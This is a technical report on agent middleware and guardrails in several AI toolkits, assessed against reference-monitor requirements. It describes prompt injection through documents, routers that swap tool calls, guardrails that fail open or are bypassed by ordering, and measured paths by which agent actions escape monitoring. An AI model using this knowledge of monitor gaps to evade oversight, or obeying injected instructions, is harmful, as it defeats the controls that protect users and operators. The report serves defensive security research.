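# Agent framework middleware as an oversight point and an attack surface

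## What agent middleware is and what a monitor must guarantee

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and act on the results. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Agent middleware is code that developers add to the harness and that can read, change or block these inputs, requests and results. Companies use it to log what their agents do, to keep personal data away from model providers and to stop dangerous commands before they run.

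An attacker who controls that code can change what the model reads or replace a command before the user's machine runs it. Software that monitors agents therefore needs protection too. Computer security has had a test for such software since 1972, when a study for the US Air Force set out what a checking mechanism must guarantee before anyone can rely on it.

### One request through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a file. The harness assembles the model's input: standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and finally the user's request. It sends this input to the model over the network. The model has no access to the file, so it returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its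 arguments. Here the call is for a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. The model now has the text and writes the summary. The turn ends because this response contains no tool call.

The model's only information about the file is what the harness passed on. Codex also resends the conversation so far with each model call, so an alteration to the history will usually still be there several steps later. The harness matters a good deal even when nobody is attacking it. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by LangChain, the maker of a popular toolkit for building agents. Changing only the harness raised task completion on a benchmark of terminal work from 52.8% to 66.5%.

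Other code can step in at six moments of the run:

| Moment | What passes | What code there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Before a model call | Instructions, tool list, conversation so far | The task as the model receives it |
| On the network, in either direction | The full request and the model's response | Both, outside the harness |
| Before a tool call runs | The tool's name and arguments | Which file the command opens, or whether it runs |
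| While the tool runs | Operations on files, processes and connections | Whether each operation goes ahead |
| After the tool returns | The file's text | The text that the model will summarise |
| Before the user gets the answer | The finished summary | The summary |

### Four positions for a check

The most direct place for a check is inside the agent's own process. LangChain's *Middleware overview* describes hooks, which are named points before and after each step of the agent's loop where the harness runs code that a developer has registered. Code at a hook has the tool's name and arguments in readable form. But LangChain's hooks run in the same process as the agent, so anything that can modify that process can also modify the check.

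A configuration file can also determine which code intervenes. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the hooks in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as commands or other handlers that run automatically at set points. Users define them in settings files. Codex likewise reads the address of its model service from configuration, along with an optional replacement for its standing instructions. Anyone who can write to such a file can redirect the agent without changing its program code, so the security of the check depends on who can edit the file.

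A gateway is a separate server through which an organisation sends its model or tool traffic. In Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, the gateway holds the credential for the model provider and developers log in to the gateway, which puts budgets, usage tracking and audit logs in one place. A router is a server of this kind run by a third party that gives or resells access to several providers. A model gateway handling the file request would receive the tool call in the model's response and the file's text in the following request, but the file itself is read on the user's machine, outside the gateway.

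The remaining position for a monitor is the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a tool that checks these calls before they take effect, so it can stop one harmful operation inside an otherwise harmless command. However, a system call shows that a process opened a file but little about why. *Tether* (2026) therefore translates sequences of system calls into more general actions, such as reading, copying or uploading, and applies its rules to those actions.

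*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a trade-off between detail and coverage. A gateway can inspect tool requests in full, but some actions bypass it because the harness can start tool servers locally and agent code can open connections directly. Kernel monitoring covers nearly everything the agent's processes do, but its records lack message content and include activity from unrelated programs.

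Rankings of the positions differ for the same reason. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) rates inline code and hooks as strong points of interception, gateways as moderate and after-the-fact observers as weak. *Kairos* (2026) objects that monitors at the tool layer cover only the actions an agent declares, and places its own monitor at the boundary between the agent's isolated environment and the outside. The first ranking concerns how much a check can do with a call that reaches it, while *Kairos* addresses calls that never reach the check, which are the more serious gap for a monitor facing an adversary.

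### Reading, changing and blocking

The documentation for TanStack, an open-source software project, lists what code at each hook may do. Some hooks only count tokens or write a log line. Others can change the messages, the instructions, the tool list or a tool's input, replace a tool's result, skip a tool or stop the run.

Reading is enough for an audit trail or an alarm, but rarely for a guardrail, a check meant to prevent harm. A monitor that can only read can record a file's deletion but needs the ability to block in order to prevent it. In practice, blocking also involves some changing of what the agent receives, since the agent has to learn of the refusal. *Kairos* requires that the agent be told, because an agent that does not know of a refusal may carry on as if the action had succeeded.

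Middleware that redacts data must be able to change what passes through it, even if it never blocks anything. LangChain's *Guardrails* offers four treatments for personal data: replace it with a label, mask part of it, substitute a hash (a fixed code computed from the data), or raise an error and stop. LangChain's older *piiRedactionMiddleware*, now deprecated, changed both the model's input and its tool calls. If a user typed a social security number, the middleware sent the model a placeholder instead. When the model wrote a tool call containing the placeholder, the middleware put the real number back before the tool ran.

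Technically this is the same operation as tampering, and an outside observer comparing the two ends of the exchange would find a mismatch in either case. The difference is that someone authorised to choose the rule did so, and the code applied only that rule.

Authorised rewriting can also leave auditors with a record that differs from what the model read. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes a mode of the gateway software that masks personal data in the logs but leaves the actual request unchanged. There are good privacy reasons for this. A guardrail may also cover less than its name suggests. By default, LangChain's current personal-data middleware checks the user's messages but not tool results. A phone number in the file to be summarised arrives as a tool result, so it would reach the model unchanged unless the developer had switched that check on.

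### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force asked about a new kind of risk, which arose from letting people with different security clearances share one computer. Defences at the time kept outsiders out, but the panel worried that a malicious user with legitimate access could write programs to subvert the operating system, on which all the other protections depended.

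Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, resources across the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

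- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

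The requirement that the monitor be small reflects doubt that attacking a system can show it is secure. Anderson noted that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, the only warranted conclusion is that its security is unknown.

The worked example was a Honeywell machine of the period running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism did not solve the problem. It then had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

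Recent designs for agents apply the same requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) addresses each one for ARM, a monitor between an agent and its tool server. Every tool call passes through ARM, which runs in a separate process whose rules the agent cannot modify. ARM makes its decisions using four deterministic layers that engineers can test one at a time. However, ARM is always invoked only if the deployment offers no other path to the tools, and real agents often have one. As of January 2026, for example, Codex's sandbox covered its built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits.

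A monitor is harder to keep small when its rules involve judgement. *AgentBouncer* follows the reference-monitor idea but uses a language model to assess whether requests outside its preset profile are necessary and safe. This probably handles unfamiliar cases better than a fixed list would, but it makes the monitor depend on a component that nobody can test completely in Anderson's sense. *Agenra* (2026) instead has a compact decision core written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. Even so, the compiler and runtime have to be trusted, somebody must protect the monitor and the path to the tools from modification, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that its policy omits.

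This report assesses the toolkits, hooks, gateways, routers and test harnesses described below against Anderson's three requirements. These requirements do not cover all of security. In the 1972 study, Anderson assumed that the system could identify its users and that the communication lines and hardware were protected. Anderson also warned that the compilers used to build a monitor must be free of hidden "trap doors" or have their output checked independently. Agent systems also need protected communication and trustworthy monitor software, because their traffic crosses other people's servers and their monitors are downloaded as packages.

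### Signatures, provenance and failed checks

A digital signature lets a recipient detect tampering on the communication line. The holder of a secret key computes a mark from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly those bytes. Changing a single character makes the check fail. A valid signature does not show that the content is true or safe. Authorised changes also invalidate the signature, so a client has to verify the provider's signature before any middleware restores redacted data, and the changed version has to be authenticated another way.

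Model traffic mostly lacks this mechanism. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found that third-party routers handle every request in plain text and that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study, describes the remedy they propose, in which the provider would sign its response so that a client could compare the tool call it receives with the signed version.

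Provenance attestation is a signed statement of which build process produced a software package, and from what source code. A user who checks a downloaded package's attestation can detect that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it under a familiar name. The attestation does not reveal malicious code already in the source, because it covers only the package's origin. It also does not establish which program a remote server is currently running, as remote attestation is meant to do.

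Checks also crash, time out or become unreachable. A fail-closed system then stops the action, while a fail-open system lets it through. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic advice for such cases, which they called fail-safe defaults. They advised granting access because a rule permits it, never merely because no rule forbids it. Failing closed reduces availability, as one broken check can halt every agent in a company. Failing open lets an attacker who can crash the monitor get past it without having to fool it. A check that runs but returns no verdict is a separate case. In Claude Code, if a hook returns no decision, the call goes on to the normal permission process.

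### Prompt injection and the compromised intermediary

Two attacks on the file request can look identical to the user but have different causes. In prompt injection, hostile instructions reach the model as part of its input. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants them in documents or data that the system later processes. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), traces the weakness to the blurred boundary between data and instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to the one above, in which an agent is asked to summarise a vendor's document containing a line that tells it to ignore its instructions and email internal data to a stranger. If the agent complies,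 no software has malfunctioned, because the harness delivered the document unaltered and ran the tool call that the model actually produced.

A compromised router or other middleware can replace the model's tool call on its way back, so that the harness runs a command the model never wrote. This can happen even when the document is harmless and the model's answer is correct. Training the model to resist manipulation doesn't prevent this attack, because the tool call is changed after the model writes it.

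A provider's signature would expose the replaced command but would still be valid on the injected one. To defend against injection, Palumbo and colleagues place a monitor outside the model to track what influenced each action. Their example rule blocks any message to an external recipient if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, regardless of the model's reasoning. Such a monitor can also catch a replaced command if the monitor sits between the intermediary and the tool and the command breaks one of its rules. An intermediary can also insert hostile text into the model's input instead of altering the output. The model then behaves as though it had read a poisoned document, but an investigator who opens the file on disk will find nothing wrong with it.

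## Middleware in LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and similar toolkits

Developers building an agent often start from a toolkit that supplies the agent loop, and add their own code at the points the toolkit provides. LangChain introduced its current middleware system in September 2025 to give developers more control over what went into the model. According to LangChain's *Agent Middleware* (2025), developers had too little of this control and were dropping such toolkits for custom code once their agents became complicated. LangChain released three ready-made pieces of middleware with the announcement. One paused the agent so that a person could approve its tool calls, another summarised long conversations, and the third added caching tags to requests for Anthropic's models.

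Safety was only one of several purposes of LangChain's middleware. LangChain also wanted to give developers full control over the model's input, and every piece of middleware in an agent gets that control, even middleware that doesn't need it.

### LangChain's six hooks

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes six hooks. Two execute before and after the whole run, and two before and after each model call. Code at these four hooks receives the agent's state, which is the conversation so far plus any fields developers have added, such as a counter or a user's ID. It returns nothing or a set of changes, which LangChain merges into the state. The other two hooks wrap a model call or a tool call. A wrapper receives the request and a function that carries it out. It can alter the request, call the function and alter the result.

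| Hook | What it receives | What it can change | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run, once | The conversation and other state | The state; it can end the run before any model call | Authentication, rate limits, refusing a request outright |
| Before each model call | The state at that point, including earlier tool results | The state; it can end the run or jump to another step | Message limits, validation, trimming |
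| Around each model call | Standing instructions, messages, tool list and choice of model | All of these and the response; it can skip or repeat the call | Retries, caching, switching models, hiding tools from users who lack permission |
| After each model call | The state with the new response in it | The response and the state; it can end the run or jump | Logging, checks on output |
| Around each tool call | The tool's name and arguments | The request and the result; it can skip or repeat the call | Monitoring tools, retries |
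| After the run, once | The finished conversation | The final answer | A last safety or quality check |

A wrapper can skip the function and return a stored answer without contacting the model, which saves money when a question repeats. It can also call the function several times until an attempt succeeds, or choose which model answers. One LangChain sample sends conversations of more than ten messages to a more capable model and shorter ones to a simpler model.

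Hooks at fixed moments can end a run early. In another sample, a hook counts the messages and, once there are fifty, adds a closing message and jumps to the end of the run. The hook adds this message as if it came from the model, although the model didn't write it. Anyone who later reads the transcript as evidence of how the model behaved would need another record to know this.

All the middleware in an agent works on one shared state. If two wrappers around the same model call set an ordinary field to different values, the outer wrapper's value is kept. An outer wrapper could therefore accidentally overwrite a monitor's flag that a response is suspicious. Retries can lose information too. When an outer wrapper repeats a model call, LangChain discards the state changes that inner wrappers requested during earlier attempts. This sensibly prevents an abandoned attempt from leaving partial changes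 behind, but a call counter that an inner wrapper keeps in the state could then show one call when the provider received three. An audit record is therefore safer outside the agent's state.

### The order in which middleware runs

Developers pass middleware to a LangChain agent as a list. Hooks that run before a step execute in list order, and hooks that run after it execute in reverse. Wrappers nest, with the first in the list outermost. LangChain compares this to web server middleware, where a request passes through the layers in order and the response passes back through them in reverse.

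Suppose an agent has two pieces of middleware. A redactor replaces phone numbers with the label PHONE-1 before each model call and restores the real number afterwards. A logger records the conversation before each model call and the response after it. The user types "Text Ana on 555-0142 that I'm late", and the model answers with a tool call to text PHONE-1.

If the logger comes first in the list, it records the real phone number, 555-0142, before the redactor hides it from the model. On the way back, the redactor restores the number before the logger runs, so the logger records the real number again. The log then incorrectly shows that the model read and wrote the real number.

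If the redactor comes first, the logger sits between the redactor and the model in both directions, so its log matches what the model read and wrote. However, the messaging tool receives the real number, which is not in the log.

What the logger records depends on the kind of hook as well as the order. LangChain runs every before-hook before it starts any wrapper. If the redactor replaces the number in a wrapper, the logger's before-hook records the real number even when the redactor comes first in the list. LangChain's older redactor hid data in a wrapper and restored it in an after-hook. LangChain warned that this redactor hid personal data only from the model provider, and that the originals might remain in logs, traces and saved state.

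| Arrangement | Log of the request | Model reads and writes | Log of the response | Tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logger first, redactor second | 555-0142 | PHONE-1 | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| Redactor first, logger second | PHONE-1 | PHONE-1 | PHONE-1 | 555-0142 |
| Redactor first but hiding the number in a wrapper, logger second | 555-0142 | PHONE-1 | PHONE-1 | 555-0142 |

Each log accurately records what passed its own position. An auditor needs one logger right beside the model call to see what the model received, and another right beside the tool to see what the agent did. In LangChain, the first is a wrapper at the end of the middleware list.

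LangChain advises developers to place critical middleware first. This works well for a check that rejects bad requests before other code processes them, but later middleware can still add to the request after the check has run. LangChain describes inserting extra context or user-specific text into the standing instructions as one of the most common uses of middleware. Responses pass through the list in reverse, so the first check receives the response last, after all the other middleware has edited it. A guardrail at the start of the list therefore inspects the user's original words and the nearly final answer, while one at the end inspects the model's actual input and output. A company worried about leaking data to the model provider would want its redactor at the end.

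Streaming adds another path, because the application shows the user text as it arrives. LangChain's current redactor handles this if the developer has switched on output checking. It holds back the last 128 characters of each block of text and searches them together with whatever arrives next, so it can catch an email address that arrives in two pieces. If a custom pattern matches something longer than 128 characters, the beginning may reach the user before the rest arrives.

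### NeMo Guardrails on LangChain's hooks

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit of safety checks, called rails. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains how to attach it to a LangChain agent. Input rails run at the hook before each model call, and output rails run at the hook after it. In NVIDIA's example, each rail sends a language model the company policy and the message, with a yes-or-no question about whether to block the message.

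When an input rail blocks a message, the middleware skips the model call and ends the run. When an output rail blocks a response, the middleware replaces it with a policy message. The replacement contains no tool call, so no tool runs and the loop stops. Developers can have the middleware raise an error instead. A rail can also edit a message, for example by redacting part of it, and let it continue.

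Both sets of rails run around every model call in the loop, so an agent that uses three tools in sequence is checked on all four of its model calls. A check only at the start and end of the run would miss the responses in between, including those that request tools.

The rails check only the text of a message. LangChain stores a model's tool calls in a separate field, so an agent could email someone's social security number without the rails checking the email's contents. Tool results also bypass the input rails. NVIDIA lists both as known limitations.

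An agent that reads a file and summarises it shows how much this leaves out:

1. Before the first model call, the input rails check the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call to read the file. The output rails run, but the reply's text is often empty, and they do not look at the name of the file.
3. Before the second model call, the only new message is the file's text, which the input rails skip.
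4. The model writes the summary, and the output rails check it.

The rails have run four times but checked anything new only twice. If the file contained a prompt injection, it reached the model unchecked, and the output rails would detect it only if its effects appeared in the text of a later response.

NVIDIA relies on the output rails to catch unsafe content that enters through tools, but some of these rails mistakenly treat the empty text accompanying a tool call as a violation and block it. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn the output rails off, though it warns that this removes the safety net for tool results. If a developer does this to get an agent working, the remaining guardrail still runs on every pass but doesn't inspect anything the agent reads or does after the user's request.

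### Microsoft's three kinds of middleware

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes three kinds of middleware in Agent Framework. One surrounds a whole agent run, another surrounds a single function call (Microsoft's term for a tool call), and the third surrounds a single request to the model.

Agent-run middleware receives the user's messages and the session before the run, and the agent's answer after it. It can change both. In one of Microsoft's samples, the middleware waits for a weather agent to finish and then replaces its forecast with perfect weather everywhere. Another sample, a security check, searches the latest message for the words "password" or "secret" and returns a refusal if it finds either. A check like this would miss a password in a file that the agent opened during the run.

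Function-calling middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework receives the tool's name and arguments and, after the call, its result. It can change the arguments, replace the result or prevent the call. In the C# version, it can also end the tool loop early, but Microsoft warns that this may leave a tool call in the history without a result. The conversation may then be unusable for further runs.

Chat-client middleware receives the messages and options before they reach the model, and then the raw response. It runs inside the tool loop, so it also handles the requests that carry tool results back to the model. For the file summary, agent-run middleware would run once, function-calling middleware once and chat-client middleware twice. On its second run, chat-client middleware would receive the file's text, so a developer could search tool results for injected instructions there or in function-calling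 middleware.

Each piece of middleware calls the next in a chain, and if one doesn't, nothing after it runs. In the Python version, developers can register middleware on the agent, where it applies to every run, or on a single run. The agent's middleware wraps the run's middleware. For example, if the agent has a redactor and a developer adds a logger for one run, the logger sits inside the redactor and records the redacted text.

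Because of this nesting, middleware for a single run acts on a request after the agent's permanent checks, so code that can start a run with its own middleware can alter what those checks approved. Developers should therefore treat the right to add middleware to a run as a security permission and grant it separately from the right to use the agent.

### OpenAI, Google and CrewAI

OpenAI's Agents SDK has guardrails, which are more specific than general middleware. Each guardrail checks input, output or a tool call and either lets the run continue or halts it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the function tools a developer has attached them to. For sensitive actions, the SDK can also pause a run, save its state and resume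 once someone approves the tool call.

The SDK's JavaScript documentation describes two limits on these guardrails. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent to reduce delay, so OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail is triggered, though developers can make the agent wait for the check to finish. Tool guardrails do not apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. Those built-in tools can do a lot of damage, and developers have to safeguard them by other means, such as human approval.

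Even a short guardrail can contain a mistake, as in a sample from the same documentation that is meant to block requests for help with maths homework. Its condition is reversed, so it trips when the checking model classifies a request as not homework. The equivalent sample in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition. A single test would reveal the error in the first sample, and LangChain recommends testing middleware on its own before adding it to an agent.

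Google's Agent Development Kit has callbacks, which a developer attaches to one agent, and plugins, which a developer registers once for every agent, model call and tool in an application. The kit's *Plugins* guide recommends plugins for security guardrails. A plugin can observe and return nothing, amend the data for the next step, or replace that step by returning a value. When it returns a value, the software also skips any later plugins and the agent's own callbacks.

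That last rule means the order of plugins affects security. Google suggests using plugins for caching, among other things. If a caching plugin runs before a policy plugin and finds a stored answer, the policy plugin does not run on that request. The caching plugin returns the stored answer even if the company has tightened its policy since the answer was saved.

CrewAI is a toolkit for running teams of agents. Its hooks cover the start of a run, model calls, tool calls, individual steps and the final output. A hook can observe, change or replace the data passing through it, or abort the operation. Global hooks run first, then the hooks of a particular team, in the order the developer registered them. When a hook blocks a tool call, CrewAI notifies the agent in a short message that a hook blocked it.

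| Toolkit | Reads | Changes | Blocks | If the check errors | Who can register it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | State, model requests and responses, tool calls and results | All of these | Yes, by ending the run or skipping a call | No general rule; the advice is to keep errors from crashing the agent | The developer, when creating the agent |
| Microsoft | Runs, function calls and requests to the model | Inputs and results at each level | Yes, by stopping the chain | No general rule in the guide | The developer for all runs, or the code that starts a single run |
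| OpenAI | First input, final output, calls to function tools | Tool guardrails can replace a result with a rejection; a separate filter edits model input | Yes, but input checks run in parallel by default | The run stops with an error | The developer, on an agent, a tool or all runs |
| Agent Development Kit | User messages, agent runs, model calls, tool calls and events | Most of these | Yes, by returning a value in place of the step | The application receives an error in Python, except from the hooks that report failed runs | The developer; in Python, also whoever launches the built-in server |
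| CrewAI | Runs, steps, model calls and tool calls | Inputs and results | Yes, with a dedicated abort signal | The toolkit ignores the error and continues | The developer, globally or for one team |

### When a check crashes

CrewAI is the only one of the five that documents failing open as its general rule. If a hook raises any error except the dedicated abort signal, the toolkit suppresses the error and the run continues, so that one faulty hook does not bring down a whole run. This makes sense for a hook that counts tokens, but a bug in a hook that blocks payments lets the payment through. CrewAI warns developers not to rely on ordinary errors to stop a run. The toolkit also emits a record whenever hooks run, but the listed outcomes are "proceeded", "modified" and "aborted", with none for a hook that crashed. A company could therefore have a broken guardrail for some time and see nothing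 unusual in these records.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that the company's SDK raises an error when a guardrail fails to complete and leaves the application to decide what to do next. Input guardrails run only on the first input of a run, so if the application catches the error and resumes from the saved state, the request continues without that check. OpenAI tells developers to start a fresh run instead. Output guardrails do run again when a run resumes from saved state. Because input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, a tool may have finished its work before the guardrail raises an error.

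LangChain lets whoever writes the middleware decide how to handle its errors. It advises them to handle errors gracefully and not let them crash the agent, which suggests that an uncaught error would crash it. A crash at least makes a guardrail fail closed, because the dangerous action doesn't happen. If a developer follows the advice by catching every error and letting the agent continue, the guardrail fails open and the action can go ahead unchecked. It would be safer to catch the error and end the run with an explanation, which LangChain's hooks allow.

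### Privileges inside the process

All of this middleware normally runs inside the application's process, with the application's privileges. A hook determines when code runs and what the toolkit passes to it, but does not limit what else the code can do. A logging package that only needs to read messages can generally also open the files the application can open, use the network and read credentials from memory. In LangChain's TypeScript version, middleware can also add its own tools to those the model can use.

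A guardrail and an unrelated plugin in the same process can usually modify each other, so the guardrail fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. CrewAI, for example, provides functions that remove registered hooks, which developers need between tests because global hooks last as long as the process does. These are ordinary functions, so presumably other code in the process can call them too. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify is also hard to meet. A hook may be only twenty lines long, but its result can be trusted only if no library in the process interferes with it.

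Some features offer less protection than they appear to. LangChain treats state fields whose names begin with an underscore as private, but this only means that the agent's caller does not receive them. Its TypeScript version also has a read-only context for facts such as the user's identity and role. A permission check should read the user's role from this context rather than from the shared state, because any middleware can change the shared state. This protects well against mistakes by other middleware, but probably not against hostile code in the same process.

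LangChain's guides to hooks and guardrails, and the middleware guides from Microsoft, NVIDIA and CrewAI, describe no isolation between pieces of middleware and no way for an agent to verify who wrote one. LangChain's *Share your middleware* page lists dozens of third-party packages, including prompt-injection firewalls, payment controls and tools that replace personal data with placeholders. Authors add an entry by proposing a change to LangChain's documentation, and the page includes no requirement for a security review or a signature. LangChain's maintainers may well look at each proposal, but a later release can change the package without changing its entry. A company that installs a prompt-injection firewall from the list gives the author access to every conversation the firewall inspects.

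A few of the packages limit what a malicious package installed alongside them could steal. One keeps only placeholders for credentials in the agent's code and inserts the real values when a request is sent to an approved destination.

Google's Agent Development Kit has a more direct defence against tampering. It includes a plugin that uses a secret key to sign each tool call stored in a session, and runs the tool only if the signature still verifies. If someone edits the saved session between the model's decision and the tool's execution, the check fails. The plugin does not check tools that run as steps in a fixed workflow. The signature also can't prove that the model wrote the call, because a router could have changed it before the plugin signed it. Hostile code inside the process might also be able to access the key.

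In its advice for authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI accepts that checks inside the agent are not enough. It tells developers to send the exact action the agent proposes to a separate policy component or reviewer, to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable, and to enforce independent limits on files, network access and identity. Limits enforced outside the agent's process still hold when someone has removed the guardrail inside it. OpenAI leaves developers to build these controls, since applications made with its SDK do not inherit the automatic review that Codex has.

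## Measurements of which agent actions are checked

One of Anderson's requirements was that nothing may bypass a monitor. The monitor's own log is poor evidence of this, because it doesn't record actions that bypass the monitor. Checking the requirement means comparing the log with an independent record of what the agent did. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to do this, using events in the operating system's kernel as the record.

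### How guardscope measures coverage

Toyoda and colleagues began by listing the ways in which an agent's action can take effect. For example, a harness may send a tool request to a remote server, pass it to a tool server on the same machine or start another program. They arrived at 15 such paths in nine families, and at eight placements for a control, ranging from no control at all to one in the kernel. For each path and placement they worked out which outcome to expect:

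- **Checked:** the action crosses a point where the control makes a decision.
- **Bypassed:** the action takes effect without crossing such a point.
- **Prevented:** something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, stops the action.

Some outcomes depend on how a company has connected its systems, and the analysis leaves these as conditional.

The list of paths came from studying real harnesses and from discussions with two AI models, each of which first proposed its own list. It may be incomplete. Agents use some paths far more than others, so a control that checks five of the 15 doesn't necessarily check a third of an agent's actions.

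guardscope then works in two stages. The first is a prediction from the control's source code. For each path, the analysis identifies what the control would have to intercept, looks for code that does so and cites the relevant files. The verdict is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain.

The second stage runs 15 prepared actions on a working system. Software replays the same requests every time, without a language model, so each control receives identical actions. Before measuring, guardscope sends one action that the policy must refuse and waits for the refusal to appear in the log. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would seem to have missed actions.

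During the run, a separate sensor records kernel events, and guardscope matches each action against both the control's log and the sensor's record. It accepts a logged refusal only if the sensor recorded no trace of the action. A control therefore can't get a good result by logging refusals it failed to enforce.

### What the controls checked

Toyoda and colleagues tested two gateways, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. They also tested the permission system and the policy engine built into Pi, an agent harness. Their kernel-level control was *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a research tool that enforces rules inside the operating system.

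Seven of the 15 prepared actions were tool calls. The other eight were file writes, program launches, network connections and attempts to read credentials, all made outside the tool-call channels.

| Placement of the control | Paths checked in the analysis, of 15 | What the control can inspect | What happened in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing | No checks |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The full tool request | Checked only tool calls to remote servers |
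| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 more prevented | The full tool request | Also stopped both direct network actions |
| The same, with local tool servers routed through it | 3, and 1 more prevented | The full tool request | Checked all seven tool calls |
| Harness permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session | Checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions |
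| Harness permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above | The same |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Argument values | The same, with one action refused |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history | Checked seven of the other eight actions and none of the tool calls |

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system provided more information about each request but didn't cover any more paths. In the analysis, five paths bypass every control placed outside the kernel. Those controls check an action when the harness hands over a tool call or when a request reaches the gateway. On these five paths, the action starts elsewhere or continues after that point, so combining several such controls doesn't help.

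Toyoda and colleagues derived a maximum of 13 paths that a kernel control could check, but ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions. A kernel control can check a channel only if it has a hook there, and ActPlane's deployed hooks did not cover tool calls. A documented gap also let one network action through. A real product may therefore check much less than the 13-path maximum. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

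The harness controls and ActPlane missed mostly different actions, so running a harness's permission system alongside ActPlane would presumably have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination but did not report running one.

The evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour, because the 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. The figures for the other 11 paths, and all the conditional outcomes, rest on analysis alone. Within that range the results were stable. OpenClaw, a second harness, gave the same counts as Pi with a gateway, and changing the type of processor made no difference in the placements compared. guardscope measures only whether a control had the opportunity to decide, so a "checked" action may still be a harmful one that a badly written policy allowed.

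### Coverage and visible content

The table quantifies the trade-off between coverage and detail described earlier. Gateways receive whole tool requests but check between one and three of the 15 paths. A kernel control could check 13, but it receives no tool call or session information to explain the actions it checks.

Tool-level checks don't cover what a tool does once it starts running. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code and later runs the script. A check on the later tool call shows only a request to run a script. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes the same gap in application-level records, which may omit what generated scripts and child processes do.

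To find out how much the missing content matters in the kernel, Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for their coding agents. They found 1,361 rules, which divide as follows:

| What a control needs in order to enforce the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| An understanding of reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
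| A single operation, such as running a command or opening a file | 29% |
| The order of several operations, or where data came from | 16% |

ActPlane can enforce rules of the last two kinds, which make up 45% of the total. It cannot enforce the 38% that depend on file contents, even though the kernel handles all of those files. Many of these rules concern coding style, so the percentages might be quite different for a set of security rules.

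Rules also tend to be vague. A kernel control can't enforce "run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent write the precise rule, since the agent has already read the project. A manipulated agent might write a useless rule, so ActPlane also accepts rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can't weaken these rules, and only they protect against a hostile agent.

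In tests, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as four alternatives. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. One alternative also worked in the kernel but gave the agent no explanation when it blocked an action. Some of ActPlane's advantage therefore probably comes from telling the agent which rule it broke and how to comply.

Other researchers have tried to make kernel records easier to interpret. *AgentSight* (2025) captures an agent's decrypted model traffic along with its system activity, so that an investigator can connect the two. *AgentLoupe* (2026) criticizes this approach because the kernel events themselves contain nothing that links them to a particular prompt. Its tool creates a label when it captures a prompt and attaches that label to the resources the agent then accesses. The labels improve the audit trail, but they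 can't establish whether an action was appropriate.

### Whether a pause stops the agent

A control that intercepts an action can still fail if the agent keeps acting while a person decides what to do. Many frameworks let developers pause a run for human approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these features prevent further actions in six frameworks: LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LangChain's runtime for agents.

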